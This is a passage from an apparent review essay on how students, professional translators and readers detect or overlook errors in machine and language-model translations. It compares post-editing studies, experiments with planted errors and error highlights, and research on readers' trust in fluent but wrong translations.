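Another way to examine the role of knowledge is to study people who post-edit translations of their own writing, since they already know what the source means. In *Second language learners' post-editing strategies for machine translation errors*, Shin and Chon (2023) had 57 Korean university students write an essay in Korean, put it through Google Translate and post-edit the English. Of the 931 machine-translated sentences, 331 contained errors. The students left 68 of the 236 mistranslations (29%), 17 of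 the 61 missing words (28%) and 19 of the 58 grammar errors (33%) unchanged. They were therefore no more likely to leave in an error of meaning than an error of grammar.

This result runs against the usual pattern, in which reviewers repair grammar and miss errors of meaning, and there are at least three possible reasons. The students knew what each sentence was supposed to mean. They were writing in a foreign language, so grammar errors may not have stood out as they would to a native speaker. They had also just done an exercise on typical machine errors between Korean and English. The study had no comparison group to separate these reasons. It also counted an error as ignored only if the student did nothing about it, so some errors that students acted on may have stayed wrong.

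Even with their own essays, students with advanced English ignored errors significantly less often than those one level below. Shin and Chon also rated how fully each English sentence conveyed the Korean, on a scale from 1 to 5. Editing raised the advanced group's average from 4.46 to 4.60. The lower group's average went from 4.51 to 4.53 after half an hour of editing, a difference that could easily be chance.

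### ChatGPT's errors in a German news item

Language models write more fluently than the systems in these studies, so their errors of meaning might be even harder to see. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (2026), Mihalache and Varela Salinas gave 20 translation undergraduates a German news item about Spanish inflation. Each student used the same one-sentence prompt to have ChatGPT-4.5 translate it into Spanish, then post-edited the result, with 45 minutes in class for both steps. The students were native speakers of Spanish with intermediate German, and they could use dictionaries and the Spanish financial press.

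The researchers recorded 67 errors in the machine translations. Students corrected 37 of these (55%), left 23 unchanged and replaced 7 with different errors. They also introduced 28 errors into wording that had been correct.

| Type of error | In the machine text | Corrected | Not corrected | Introduced by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 20 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Tense and aspect | 14 | 3 | 11 | 4 |
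| Number and symbol formats, and similar conventions | 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Syntax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Style | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Transfer of meaning | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Other | 10 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 67 | 37 | 30 | 28 |

Students fixed every style and format error, half the terminology errors and only 3 of the 14 tense errors. Of the 23 errors they left untouched, 9 were in tense, 7 in terminology and 3 in the transfer of meaning. This is close to what the wrong-search explanation from the previous section predicts, because a Spanish speaker can spot a badly formatted number without looking at the German but has to check the German to spot a wrong tense.

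Errors that are hard to see are not necessarily serious, though. In one of the paper's examples of an uncorrected tense error, the German has experts who "had expected" (*hatten erwartet*) a larger rise in prices, and the Spanish has "were expecting" (*esperaban*), which would mislead few readers. A loss of meaning in the sample translation printed with the study is more serious. The European Central Bank's inflation target of "just under two per cent" (*knapp zwei Prozent*) became 2 per cent, and readers could not tell from the Spanish sentence that anything was missing.

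The German text was also only 127 words long. Since everyone translated the same few sentences, the 14 tense errors probably come from a handful of verbs, each counted once for every student who received it. A different news item could easily have produced a different ranking of error types.

A larger problem is that Mihalache and Varela Salinas recorded errors and changes for only 12 of the 20 students. They write that the other eight left no machine errors uncorrected and made only correct and necessary changes. But the coding had a category for machine errors that students corrected, so a student who corrected even one should appear in the data. The eight blank records make sense only if ChatGPT gave those students perfect translations, which is unlikely given what the other 12 received, or if the coding was incomplete. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the eight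 had confidently left good text alone, had hardly engaged with the task, or had accepted the output because it was fluent.

Including those eight students could change the 55% correction rate considerably. The other 12 received an average of 5.6 machine errors each. If the eight received as many, the correction rate for the whole class would range from 33% if they corrected none to 73% if they corrected all of them.

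### Changing what was already right

The machine's versions contained 67 errors and the students' finished texts contained 58. Students corrected 37 errors, but they introduced 28 in wording that had been correct and replaced another 7 machine errors with new ones, so 35 of the final 58 were new. These counts give every error equal weight, so they don't show whether the finished texts were more or less misleading than the drafts. For example, one student changed *los precios al consumidor* (consumer prices) to *los precios al por menor* (retail prices), which means something different in economics, while another changed "1,9 por ciento" to "1.9 %", which only breaks a Spanish convention.

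Students made another 37 changes that replaced one correct wording with another, mostly in terminology and style. Such preferential changes do not harm the text, but they take time, and each could introduce an error.

Over-editing was also common among the Korean students, who altered 185 of the 600 sentences that needed no change (31%). Most of these changes were harmless, but Shin and Chon judged that overcorrection made 68 sentences worse. One student changed the machine's statement that the internet "has brought us into contact with a variety of cultures" to say that it "knows more a variety of cultures". Shin and Chon noticed that learners tended to replace the machine's wording with words they felt safe with, and they borrow the term "lexical teddy bears" for such words. One student who was unsure of "trove" changed a "treasure trove of knowledge" to a "treasury".

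The Spanish students rewrote good sentences and left bad ones alone, often within the same short text, which makes it harder to attribute missed errors to laziness or blind trust in the machine. Only telling them to trust the machine less might lead them to change even more of what was right. Mihalache and Varela Salinas recommend that students check meaning before style and learn to justify each decision to change the text or leave it as it is, but their study did not test whether this works.

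### Does it matter who students think wrote the text?

If students trust machines too much, we would expect them to correct less when they believe a machine wrote the translation. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation*, asked 16 Chinese master's students to revise two short English translations, one of a news text and one of a literary essay. Each student received one translation by a human and one by DeepL, a neural system, without being told which was which. They had to guess whether a human or a machine had translated each text, explain why, and then correct it. The researchers matched the translations so that each contained eight errors with a combined weight of 14, counting critical errors as 2 and minor ones as 1.

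A student's score was the weight of the errors corrected minus the weight of any errors introduced, all divided by 14. A perfect revision would score 1, and a revision that introduced errors of the same total weight as those it corrected would score 0.

| Text | Students who thought a machine wrote it | Students who thought a human wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| News, machine translation | 0.20 (7 students) | 0.29 (1 student) |
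| News, human translation | 0.04 (4 students) | 0.20 (4 students) |
| Literary, machine translation | 0.30 (6 students) | 0.29 (2 students) |
| Literary, human translation | none | 0.01 (8 students) |

With the news text, students did better when they thought a human had translated it. With the literary text, this belief made almost no difference to how well they revised the machine's version. Li and Daems suggest that students revise best when they distrust the source, which they take to be human translators for news and machines for literature. The groups are far too small to support this, since the 0.29 for machine-translated news is one person's score. Li and Daems also did not test these differences statistically.

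That student's reasoning also shows why the comparison would be hard to interpret even with many more participants. The student noticed that the name of China's Belt and Road Initiative was wrong and concluded from this error that a human must have written the text, thinking that a machine would have got such a term right. Anyone who judges the source by reading closely may correct more errors because of that close reading, whatever they conclude. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the belief themselves. Li and Daems report that Daems and Macken did so with professional translators in 2020, by telling some of them that a machine translation was human work. Those translators made the most changes and improved the text the most. This suggests that people check machine output less thoroughly when they know what it is, though the participants were professionals, not students.

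The students' scores were low whatever they believed. Even the best average, 0.30, means they removed a net 4 of the 14 points of error. They did better with the machine's literary translation than with the human one (0.30 against 0.01), a statistically significant difference. The machine's version had twice as many accuracy errors, which Li and Daems think were easier to notice. DeepL's English was often clumsy here, as in "the second hand on the clock move one by one", so this result doesn't contradict the idea that reviewers miss errors of meaning in fluent text.

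### Post-editing compared with translating from scratch

Missing some errors when editing machine output would matter less if students made just as many when they translated without a machine. Two studies of students translating from English into Chinese compared the two methods and reached different results.

In *The impact of machine translation on the translation quality*, Zhang and Qian (2023) had ten second-year undergraduates translate one text of about 300 words from scratch and post-edit a machine translation of another. The post-edited texts averaged 17.9 accuracy errors, compared with 14.4 in the texts translated from scratch, while the number of fluency errors hardly differed. Three experienced teachers also gave the post-edited work lower marks for both fluency and accuracy. Even so, eight of the ten students felt more confident when post-editing.

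The students' errors also became more alike. Seven of the ten kept the machine's rendering of "English speakers with no other language" as "English users", which omits that they speak only English. In the text they translated from scratch, students who mistranslated the same phrase each made a different error.

Jia, Carl and Wang, in *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?* (2019), found no loss of accuracy from post-editing. Their study used 30 first-year master's students and four texts of about 150 words each. Raters scored accuracy from 1 to 4. On a dishwasher manual, post-edited sentences averaged 3.20 and sentences translated from scratch averaged 3.29. On a Coca-Cola brochure, the averages were 3.19 and 3.16. Neither difference was significant.

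The two studies have different strengths. Jia and colleagues had one group translate each text while the other group post-edited it, so a difficult text would have affected both methods equally. In Zhang and Qian's experiment, the students post-edited one text and translated the other. The researchers carefully matched the texts for difficulty, but any difference that remained would look like an effect of the machine. Their error counts are more reliable, however, because two people marked every error and settled their disagreements. In the study by Jia and colleagues, the four raters agreed on accuracy barely more than chance would predict (0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they rated the work of only six students. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that the two methods are equally accurate. When the raters had to choose the best version of each sentence,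 they picked one translated from scratch 60% of the time and a post-edited one 34% of the time.

The two results could both be right. The master's students were further along in training and could look things up online, while the undergraduates had only a printed dictionary. If students miss errors mainly because they lack knowledge, a machine translation should do the most harm to those who know least and have the fewest ways to look things up.

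Another result from Jia and colleagues bears more directly on whether students repair form but neglect meaning. On the Coca-Cola brochure, post-editing significantly improved the machine translation's fluency (from 3.0 to 3.33) but not its accuracy (from 3.03 to 3.19). On the dishwasher manual, it improved both. The researchers think the machine's version of the brochure was already accurate enough to leave little room for improvement. The students may also have focused on style, since several wrote that the general texts left them less room for it than they were used to.

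### What a finished text can't show about attention

All these studies infer what students did from what they handed in, and a student could have left "moved to" unchanged for several reasons. A changed verb is also ambiguous, since a student who replaced "moved to" with "transferred to" would have edited the verb that needed correcting, but not because of its error in meaning.

Keystroke logs give only limited evidence of how carefully students check machine output. Jia and colleagues logged every keystroke and found that students paused less when post-editing than when translating, by about 2.2 seconds per word for specialised texts and 1.3 for general ones. They may have been checking less, but they also had fewer sentences to compose. The researchers suggest that people stop looking for alternatives once the machine's version seems good enough. A keystroke log can't show whether they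 compared that version with the source before they stopped.

Students give conflicting accounts of what they focus on when editing. The 33 Vietnamese undergraduates whom Nguyen, Le and colleagues surveyed and interviewed for *Human Decision-Making and Editing Behavior in AI-Supported Translation* (2026) said they used AI selectively and edited mostly for meaning and appropriateness. Some of the master's students in the keystroke study also said they concentrated on accuracy when post-editing. Zhang and Qian's undergraduates, by contrast, said they put their extra effort mainly into awkward phrasing. All of them may have been sincere, but students can't report errors they didn't notice, and the students who felt more confident about their post-edited texts had produced less accurate ones.

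Asking students afterwards about a phrase they missed would tell researchers more than any further count of errors, but Yamada did not ask his students what "turned to" means in the sentence about Amelio.

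## Planted errors and error highlights: experiments with professional translators

Researchers can test whether translators miss errors through inattention or lack of knowledge by planting an error in a machine translation, highlighting it for some translators but not others, and comparing how many in each group correct it. Both groups should know about the same amount, so any extra corrections in the group that sees the highlight come from translators who would otherwise have overlooked the error.

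Suppose translators can fix 90% of the planted errors once they notice them, but notice only 70% on their own. They will correct 63% without highlights (0.9 × 0.7) and up to 90% with them, provided they look at every highlight and take it seriously. Of the 37 errors in every 100 that they leave uncorrected without highlights, 27 remain because of inattention and 10 because of a lack of knowledge.

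A highlight directs the eye and also hints that something is wrong. A translator who had accepted a phrase might then reconsider it or open a dictionary. Being more suspicious in general helps less here than in the Moses experiments, because a translator has to write the right words to correct an error.

### Eight translators and sixteen planted errors

Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) report the largest effect of highlighting in *Smarter edits?*, a small experiment with eight freelance translators. All were native Dutch speakers, and seven had at least five years' experience. They post-edited a language model's Dutch translations of eight English texts, four news and four biomedical, each about 200 words long. The researchers had planted two critical errors in each translation, such as a changed negation, a serious mistranslation or a serious omission.

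Each translator edited two texts in each of four conditions:

- no highlights;
- highlights from xCOMET, a quality-estimation program that marks suspect words in yellow (minor errors) or orange (major ones);
- highlights on the words that a language model changed when asked to correct the translation;
- the same highlights with the model's correction, which the translator could insert with a click.

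| Condition | Planted errors fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 20 of 32 | 62.5% |
| xCOMET highlights | 29 of 32 | 90.6% |
| Highlights from the model's corrections | 29 of 32 | 90.6% |
| Highlights with suggested corrections | 27 of 32 | 84.4% |

The percentages come from the paper, but the counts differ from the ones it prints, which are 80, 125, 125 and 121 errors fixed, with a total of 128. With 16 errors and eight translators, 128 is the total for all four conditions together, so each condition has 32. If translators had fixed 125 of 128 errors, the share would be 98%, not 91%. The paper also reports that they fixed 79% of the planted errors in news texts and 83% in biomedical ones, which fits the smaller counts. Van Tellingen and colleagues have released the edited texts, so a recount could establish the correct figures.

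The translators left twelve errors uncorrected without highlights and three with them. By the reasoning above, they missed about nine of the twelve through inattention, though they could have corrected them. This is better evidence of inattention than anything in the studies of students, but the numbers are small and the paper reports no significance test. If the cases were independent, a difference as large as 20 corrections against 29 would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Each translator contributed four cases to each condition, however, so the cases aren't independent and the uncertainty is greater.

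The 91% rate also depended on every planted error being highlighted, which the software did not achieve by itself. xCOMET marked 11 of the 16 planted errors and the language model changed 10. In each case, the researchers tagged the rest by hand. If they had left those errors unmarked and translators had fixed them at the unaided rate, the overall rate would have been 80% to 82%, a gain of 18 or 19 points instead of 28. The gain would have been smaller still if the highlights elsewhere had made translators less careful with unmarked text.

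The hand-made tags may also have stood out. The researchers tagged these errors as major, while all the highlights from the model's corrections were minor and therefore yellow. If the tags appeared in the usual orange for major errors, they were the only orange marks in that condition.

Highlights made no measurable difference to speed or to the overall quality of the translations, as scored by another experienced translator. This is compatible with the gain on planted errors, because nine extra corrections among eight translators is about one each in 400 words of text, which would barely change the average score for all the sentences. With eight participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain in speed.

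Five of the eight translators said in interviews that the highlights had made no difference to whether they noticed errors they might otherwise have missed. Seven said the suggested corrections had helped them notice such errors, although they fixed two fewer planted errors with suggestions than with highlights alone. Someone who fixes a highlighted error cannot know whether they would have found it unaided. A suggestion shows a better wording, so its contribution is easier to see. Six translators also thought the suggestions had made them faster, but the time records did not confirm this for the group.

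### A larger experiment with a smaller gain

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger experiment, found a smaller effect. Twenty-four professionals, half working into Italian and half into Dutch, post-edited neural machine translations of 51 English documents. The documents were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, about 6,760 words in total. Each translator worked in only one condition. The researchers first measured everyone's speed so that, in each language, they could assign one faster, one average and one slower translator to each condition.

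One group had no highlights. Another had human highlights, which marked words that at least two of three other translators had changed when post-editing the same text. A third had xCOMET highlights. The last group's highlights marked words about which the translation system was uncertain. To find these, the researchers ran the system ten times with random parts of its network switched off and chose the words whose probabilities varied most.

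The researchers planted the same 13 critical errors in both languages. Six translators saw each error in each condition. Translators without highlights edited 44% of the errors, compared with 63% for those with human highlights and 60% for each of the other two groups. The next table groups the errors by type.

| Planted error | No highlights | Human | xCOMET | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
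| Wrong acronym (4 errors) | 4% | 46% | 29% | 38% |
| Wrong or swapped numbers (2) | 42% | 67% | 75% | 58% |
| Wrong or literally translated name or title (3) | 61% | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong term (1) | 67% | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| Verb turned into its opposite (1) | 67% | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| Negation removed (1) | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Added content (1) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |
| All 13 | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

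Without highlights, translators corrected a wrong acronym once in 24 opportunities. These errors mainly test attention, because fixing an acronym often only requires copying letters from the source. They account for about half to two-thirds of the overall gain from highlights, depending on the type of highlight. For the other nine errors, highlights raised the correction rate from 61% to between 70% and 74%. The 61% rate without highlights is very close to the 62.5% in the 2026 experiment, so the two studies' findings on how much professionals miss are more similar than their totals suggest.

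The removed negation is the closest example in either study to the hospital leaflet. The English said that "no significant differences were found" in the patients' principal diagnoses, and the altered translation said that significant differences were found. Three of the six translators without highlights corrected it. xCOMET and the uncertainty method both marked the error in both languages, but only three translators corrected it with xCOMET's highlights and only two with the uncertainty method's.

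Six people per condition are too few to show that highlights never help with negation. But highlights may plausibly help less with it, because nobody can highlight a missing word. The highlight has to go on the words around the gap, here "significant differences", and a translator who checks that phrase will find that it correctly translates the English.

It is tempting to attribute the higher rate in the 2026 study to the hand-made tags, but complete marking can't be the whole explanation. The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, and translators still left 40% of them. The studies differ in several other ways:

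- Van Tellingen's team planted an error every 100 words, compared with about one every 520 words in the earlier study. Rarer errors may have made the earlier translators more complacent.
- In the 2026 study, each translator worked both with and without highlights. In the earlier one, different people worked in each condition, so one careless translator could lower a condition's rate considerably.
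- The 2026 translators shared their screens in a recorded video call, which may have encouraged them to deal with every mark.
- Four of the 13 earlier errors were wrong acronyms, and translators often left these alone even with highlights.

Nobody has varied these factors separately, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain. Both studies find a gain on planted errors, and the earlier one suggests that the gain depends on where the highlights fall. xCOMET highlighted six of the planted errors in both languages, and translators corrected 78% of these, compared with 61% without highlights. For the four errors it highlighted in only one language, the rate was 52%, compared with 21% without highlights. For the three it did not highlight in either language, the rate was 36%, compared with 39% without highlights.

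The results for the human highlights fit this pattern less well. One of the wrong acronyms was not highlighted in either language, yet its correction rate rose from 0% to 58%. It was in the same segment as another wrong acronym, which was highlighted in Dutch, so translators who noticed one may have also checked the other.

### Errors the machine made itself

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the errors a machine makes. Sarti and colleagues had other translators list the errors in 148 segments, before and after post-editing. The figures below are averages for the three translators in each condition. "Form" combines two of the researchers' categories, style and linguistic errors (such as grammar and spelling).

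| Major errors | Machine text | No highlights | Human | xCOMET | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Italian | 26 | 12 | 6 | 22 | 30 |
| Accuracy, Dutch | 32 | 20 | 26 | 20 | 14 |
| Form, Italian | 29 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Form, Dutch | 7 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |

Translators without highlights reduced major errors of form across the two languages from 36 to 11 (69%), but major errors of accuracy only from 58 to 32 (45%). Professionals, too, seem to leave a larger share of serious errors of meaning uncorrected than of form. This agrees with what Comparin and Mendes found for English–Italian post-editing in 2017.

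The pattern is reversed for minor errors. Post-editing without highlights reduced minor accuracy errors by 32% (from 71 to 48) but minor errors of form by only 9% (from 119 to 108). In the 2026 experiment, professionals dealt mainly with serious errors. In the news texts, major errors fell from 0.62 to 0.10 per sentence, averaged over all conditions, while minor errors hardly changed (from 1.14 to 1.13). The translators had been told to make minimal edits and not to spend long on polishing, and they may have introduced some of the remaining minor errors themselves. Neither result suggests that translators correct only the grammar.

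The highlights did not clearly reduce the machine's own errors of meaning. In Italian and Dutch combined, 32 major accuracy errors remained without highlights, 32 with human highlights, 42 with xCOMET highlights and 44 with highlights from the uncertainty method. Translators working into Italian with uncertainty highlights finished with more major accuracy errors than the machine text had contained, although in Dutch the same method left the fewest of these errors.

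The difference between the two languages is more likely to come from the individual translators than from the highlights, since each figure describes only three people and no obvious property of the highlights would make them help in one language and harm in the other. Planted errors such as a reversed number are also more clear-cut than many real ones, since translators can reasonably disagree about, for example, a loose rendering of a Reddit comment. The gain on planted errors is therefore evidence that professionals overlook errors they could fix, but much weaker evidence that highlighting makes finished translations more accurate.

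### The cost of false and missing highlights

Earlier attempts to help translators with quality estimation mostly had mixed results. Van Tellingen and colleagues recount that, for statistical systems, researchers showed translators a score or a traffic light for each sentence. These saved work only in some cases, such as when the machine translation was poor or the predictions were accurate enough. In 2021, Shenoy and colleagues tried marking individual words and argued that software would need an F1 score of at least 80% to be useful. F1 combines the share of marks that are right with the share of errors that the software marks.

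Making highlights more accurate may not be enough to help translators catch more errors. In the experiment by Sarti and colleagues, translators corrected 63% of planted errors with human highlights, barely more than the 60% corrected with automatic ones. Those who used the human highlights did not generally find them useful, although one said they made editing faster and somewhat easier.

In the 2026 experiment, three of the eight translators said the highlights had slowed them down, mainly because they had to identify and delete the false ones. The highlights also made some translators doubt their own knowledge, particularly with unfamiliar news topics. Three translators found the highlights distracting, while two liked having them as a safety net. Some translators in the earlier study also called the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes".

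The effect of highlights on speed seems to depend on the text. Sarti and colleagues compared translators' speed with highlights to their speed in a later task without them. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of those who had used highlights were slower with them, taking up to twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with them, by up to three times. The researchers think this is because translators stop to check the terminology when a medical term is marked, but can quickly reword an awkward phrase.

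Translators in the 2026 study changed about half of the highlighted passages, 48% for xCOMET and 53% for the highlights from the model's corrections. The unchanged passages were not necessarily false alarms, nor the changed ones errors, since people may edit a passage just because it is marked. Sarti and colleagues looked for this effect by checking how often translators without highlights changed the same characters. In Italian, translators who saw the human highlights changed 37% of the marked characters, compared with 18% for those who did not. In Dutch, the figures were 26% and 28%. Highlights may therefore have encouraged editing in Italian but not in Dutch.

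A more serious risk is that translators will treat unmarked text as already checked, which would be a form of automation bias. The two languages give opposite answers here as well:

| Unmarked characters changed in social media posts | Translators with xCOMET highlights | Translators without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 8% | 17% |
| Italian | 18% | 6% |

The differences are in the same directions for the other types of highlight and for the biomedical texts. Sarti and colleagues note that the difference in how Dutch and Italian translators respond was consistent across participants, and they suggest that cultural factors may explain it.

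A simpler possibility is that the apparent effects of highlights reflect differences between individual translators. Within each language, every comparison uses the same three translators who worked without highlights. The translators without highlights changed 14% of all characters in Dutch but only 5% in Italian. The groups with highlights differed much less between languages, at 9% to 11% in Dutch and 12% to 16% in Italian. If the three Dutch translators happened to edit heavily and the three Italian translators lightly, highlights would appear to reduce editing in Dutch and increase it in Italian even if they had neither effect.

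One planted error, a piece of added content, fits the idea of neglect better. xCOMET had not marked it in either language, and only three of the six translators with xCOMET highlights dealt with it, compared with all six without highlights. But a single error can't establish the effect, and some translators described the opposite reaction, saying they disregarded the highlights and checked each sentence themselves when they saw the software miss errors.

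Translators' trust in highlights may depend partly on how easy the highlights are to interpret. Translators in the 2026 study rated the highlights from the model's corrections as significantly more accurate than xCOMET's, although xCOMET's overlapped more with the words that translators working without highlights had changed. xCOMET sometimes marked only part of a word, leaving the translator to guess what was wrong, and translators can easily dismiss a mark that looks arbitrary even when it covers a real error.

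Suggested corrections avoid some of this guesswork. According to van Tellingen and colleagues, translators treated a wrong highlight with a suggestion as a matter of preference instead of a distraction. They accepted 49% of the suggestions on average, with individuals ranging from 27% to 77%. The language model had missed six of the planted errors, so it presumably had no proper correction to offer for those. This might explain the slightly lower rate with suggestions (84%). The experiment did not test how often translators would accept deliberately planted wrong suggestions. A professional can at least check a doubtful suggestion against the source, unlike a reader who doesn't know the source language.

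### When the translator does not know the subject

Highlighting an error helps only if the reviewer can fix it. Professional translators usually know the source language well but may not know the subject, and a comparison by Minder and colleagues suggests how much that could matter. Two groups of post-editors corrected French machine translations of English abstracts about language technology. One group was 16 researchers in the field, who were encouraged to edit abstracts of their own papers. The other was four people from a translation programme, described in the study as "translators" but drawn from a pool that included linguists, students and professors.

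The researchers annotated 24 machine-translated texts that both groups had edited.

| | Language-technology experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the machine text | 353 | 358 |
| Corrected | 255 (72.2%) | 194 (54.2%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 30 (8.5%) | 33 (9.2%) |
| Left unmodified | 68 (19.3%) | 131 (36.6%) |
| New errors in correct text | 33 | 26 |

These shares are higher than the paper's own figures for unmodified errors, 14% for the experts and 30% for the translators, because the paper divides by all the edits it coded, including changes to text that was already correct. When the share is calculated from the errors alone, the translators left errors unmodified almost twice as often as the experts did.

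Minder and colleagues give no significance test for this gap. They write that the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant, but they say this in a sentence about the new errors (33 against 26) and give no test result. A gap of 131 to 68 would be very unlikely by chance if every error were independent. But there were only four translators, and one or two of them could have produced much of the difference. For instance, all the critical errors in the edited texts came from one text by one translator.

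Subject knowledge probably explains part of the gap. The experts' finished texts contained about 38 terminology errors and the translators' about 61, so terminology accounts for roughly 23 of the 59 extra errors the translators left. A translator who does not know the established French term for a concept in language technology may see nothing wrong with the machine's version. Highlighting it would prompt the translator to look for the correct term but would not supply that term.

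The experts also had other advantages. Many were probably reading about their own research, so they knew what each sentence was supposed to mean, as the Korean students did with their own essays. They were also readier to make changes, replacing correct wording with other correct wording 99 times, compared with 49 for the translators. Someone who rewrites more will remove some errors along the way. The translators may have followed the usual post-editing rule of leaving alone whatever seemed acceptable.

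Omissions and overly literal translations were among the five most common error types in the subject experts' finished texts, but not in the translators'. Minder and colleagues conclude that the experts' texts were better in language and terminology, while the translators' were more faithful to the content of the source. That conclusion relies largely on each error type's share of the total, and the experts made fewer errors overall, so they may not have made more content errors than the translators. Still, authors who know what they meant could plausibly fail to notice when a sentence leaves some of it out.

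## Readers who do not know the source language

A patient who knows no French cannot check the translation "Treatment must be stopped before the operation" against the original. The patient can judge only whether the sentence is good English and a plausible instruction from a hospital, and it is both. A translator who missed the error could have found it by rereading the French, but this patient would have to ask someone who knows the language.

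A French-speaking nurse who sends out the leaflet may have the opposite problem, knowing what patients should do but unable to read the English. The nurse can have a machine translate the English back into French and compare the result with the original. This wouldn't help the patient, who can't read French. Researchers have studied people in both positions.

### Trust after clumsy and misleading translations

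*Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) seems to be the first study to measure how errors affect users' trust in machine translation. In the study, 89 adults in the United States read five machine translations of news passages in English. Everyone saw good translations for the first three and the fifth. For the fourth, 29 people saw another good translation, 32 saw a clumsy one, and 28 saw a misleading one, which read well but had the wrong meaning. All three versions translated the same passage, so the topic could not explain any difference between the groups.

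After each passage, participants rated their trust in the translation and in the system, and answered a question about the content. They then read a human translation and repeated their ratings. In the misleading group, Martindale and Carpuat kept only the people whose answers matched the wrong meaning, so all 28 had misunderstood the passage before they saw the correct version.

Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation but recovered as soon as participants read another good translation. After the misleading translation, it fell by only 0.21, not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. The researchers had expected misleading output to reduce trust more. In an earlier experiment on face recognition, people lost the most trust in a system when they accepted its wrong suggestion and then learned it was wrong.

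Participants' average trust in the misleading passage itself did not fall after they read a correct human translation in their own language. It was 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards. Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether participants had understood the human translation, so some may not have realised that it contradicted the passage.

This pilot study used a single passage for each kind of error. The clumsy passage was so hard to follow that half of the people who answered the other questions correctly got its question wrong. Readers may have lost trust because they couldn't understand the passage, not because it was ungrammatical. With 28 people in the misleading group, the study could also have missed a modest loss of trust.

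### Believable translations

*Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021) defines a translation's believability as how likely it seems, to a reader who doesn't understand the source, to have the same meaning. In the paper's example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The officers found the translation believable enough to act on without consulting an Arabic speaker.

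To see how believability relates to fluency and adequacy, the researchers had 63 professional translators score 1,976 segments of TED talks that neural systems had translated into English from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. The translators scored fluency and believability from the English alone, then saw the source text and scored adequacy.

Believability correlated very closely with fluency (0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match) and less closely with adequacy (0.73). Believable translations therefore tended to be right, and a reader who judges by the English alone does better than guessing. But about 22% of the translations that scored below average for adequacy scored above average for believability. In one talk, the speaker said that the negative of his film "Sputnik" had been downtown and escaped a fire. In a machine translation, it "was an interactive film", which is wrong but gives the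 reader no reason to doubt it.

About 7% of the fluent segments were not believable, and 10% of the disfluent ones were believable. For example, the translators found "we need a human body. we should eat it" fluent but not believable, and "there was a fire on 9 days ago" believable but not fluent.

The 22% is not a general rate, because the researchers chose systems they expected to produce many fluent errors. Professional translators may also be harder to fool than the public. The same people scored fluency and believability together, so one score could have influenced the other and raised the correlation.

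### Four messages in a museum

Neither study required readers to do anything with a translation. Xiao and colleagues added a decision to their experiment with 452 museum visitors, who had to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum and find something she had lost. Each visitor received four of her messages, in Spanish with an English translation. For each message, the visitor:

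1. rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic;
2. chose which of two pictures showed the place she described;
3. rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5;
4. learned whether the choice was right.

The first and last translations were correct for everyone, and the two in between contained one of three kinds of error, depending on the visitor. One group saw fluency errors that did not affect the choice of picture, such as "the white speakers hanging from the aol" ("aol" should have been "tree"). A second group saw harmless errors of meaning, and a third saw errors of meaning that pointed to the wrong picture.

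The researchers sometimes used the same mistranslation for both groups that saw errors of meaning. *Había varias pantallas chicas* means "There were several small screens", but the English translation was "There were several girls in glasses". In the harmless version, the correct picture showed a globe of screens displaying women in glasses, so a visitor who believed the English would still choose correctly. In the misleading version, the correct picture showed framed screens on a wall, and the other showed an audience watching a smiling girl in glasses.

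| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Rated fluency errors below correct translations | Rated meaning errors below correct translations | Chose worse when the error was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

"No" in the table means that Xiao and colleagues found no significant difference. Like the reviewers in earlier sections, visitors who knew some Spanish noticed when the English was odd but not when its meaning was wrong. The misleading errors lowered the accuracy of visitors' choices but had no significant effect on their confidence.

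It is less clear why visitors with no Spanish failed to mark down even the fluency errors. English speakers who tested the materials beforehand could detect them from the English alone. Perhaps visitors who knew no Spanish felt unable to call any translation wrong, and took "aol" for a word they didn't know. The group also had only 63 members. If the random assignment spread them evenly, about 21 saw each kind of error, too few to conclude that they noticed nothing. By the same calculation, the finding that misleading errors did not affect people with good Spanish depends on about 12 visitors.

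Some of the fluency errors also changed the meaning, such as "a bristle instrument" for a string instrument. The study used only four sentences for each kind of error, and each visitor saw two of them, so a different set might have given different results.

At the end, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.81 for those who had seen fluency errors, 2.90 for those who had seen misleading errors and 3.00 for those who had seen harmless errors of meaning. Xiao and colleagues report that both lower averages differed significantly from 3.00, and infer that people reconsider a tool once its errors have had negative consequences for them. This fits the pilot study, where misleading output had no visible negative consequences and hardly affected trust.

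But the differences are tiny. Each average also has a standard error of about 0.2, so a significant difference of 0.10 is surprising unless the three averages share most of that uncertainty. No group saw only correct translations, so the study can't show how much any of the errors reduced willingness.

### Over-trust or no way to check

According to Xiao and colleagues, these readers rely on faulty translations because they have no way to check them, not because they are too trusting. If the researchers are right, warning these readers that machines make mistakes would do little good, because it wouldn't help them find the mistakes.

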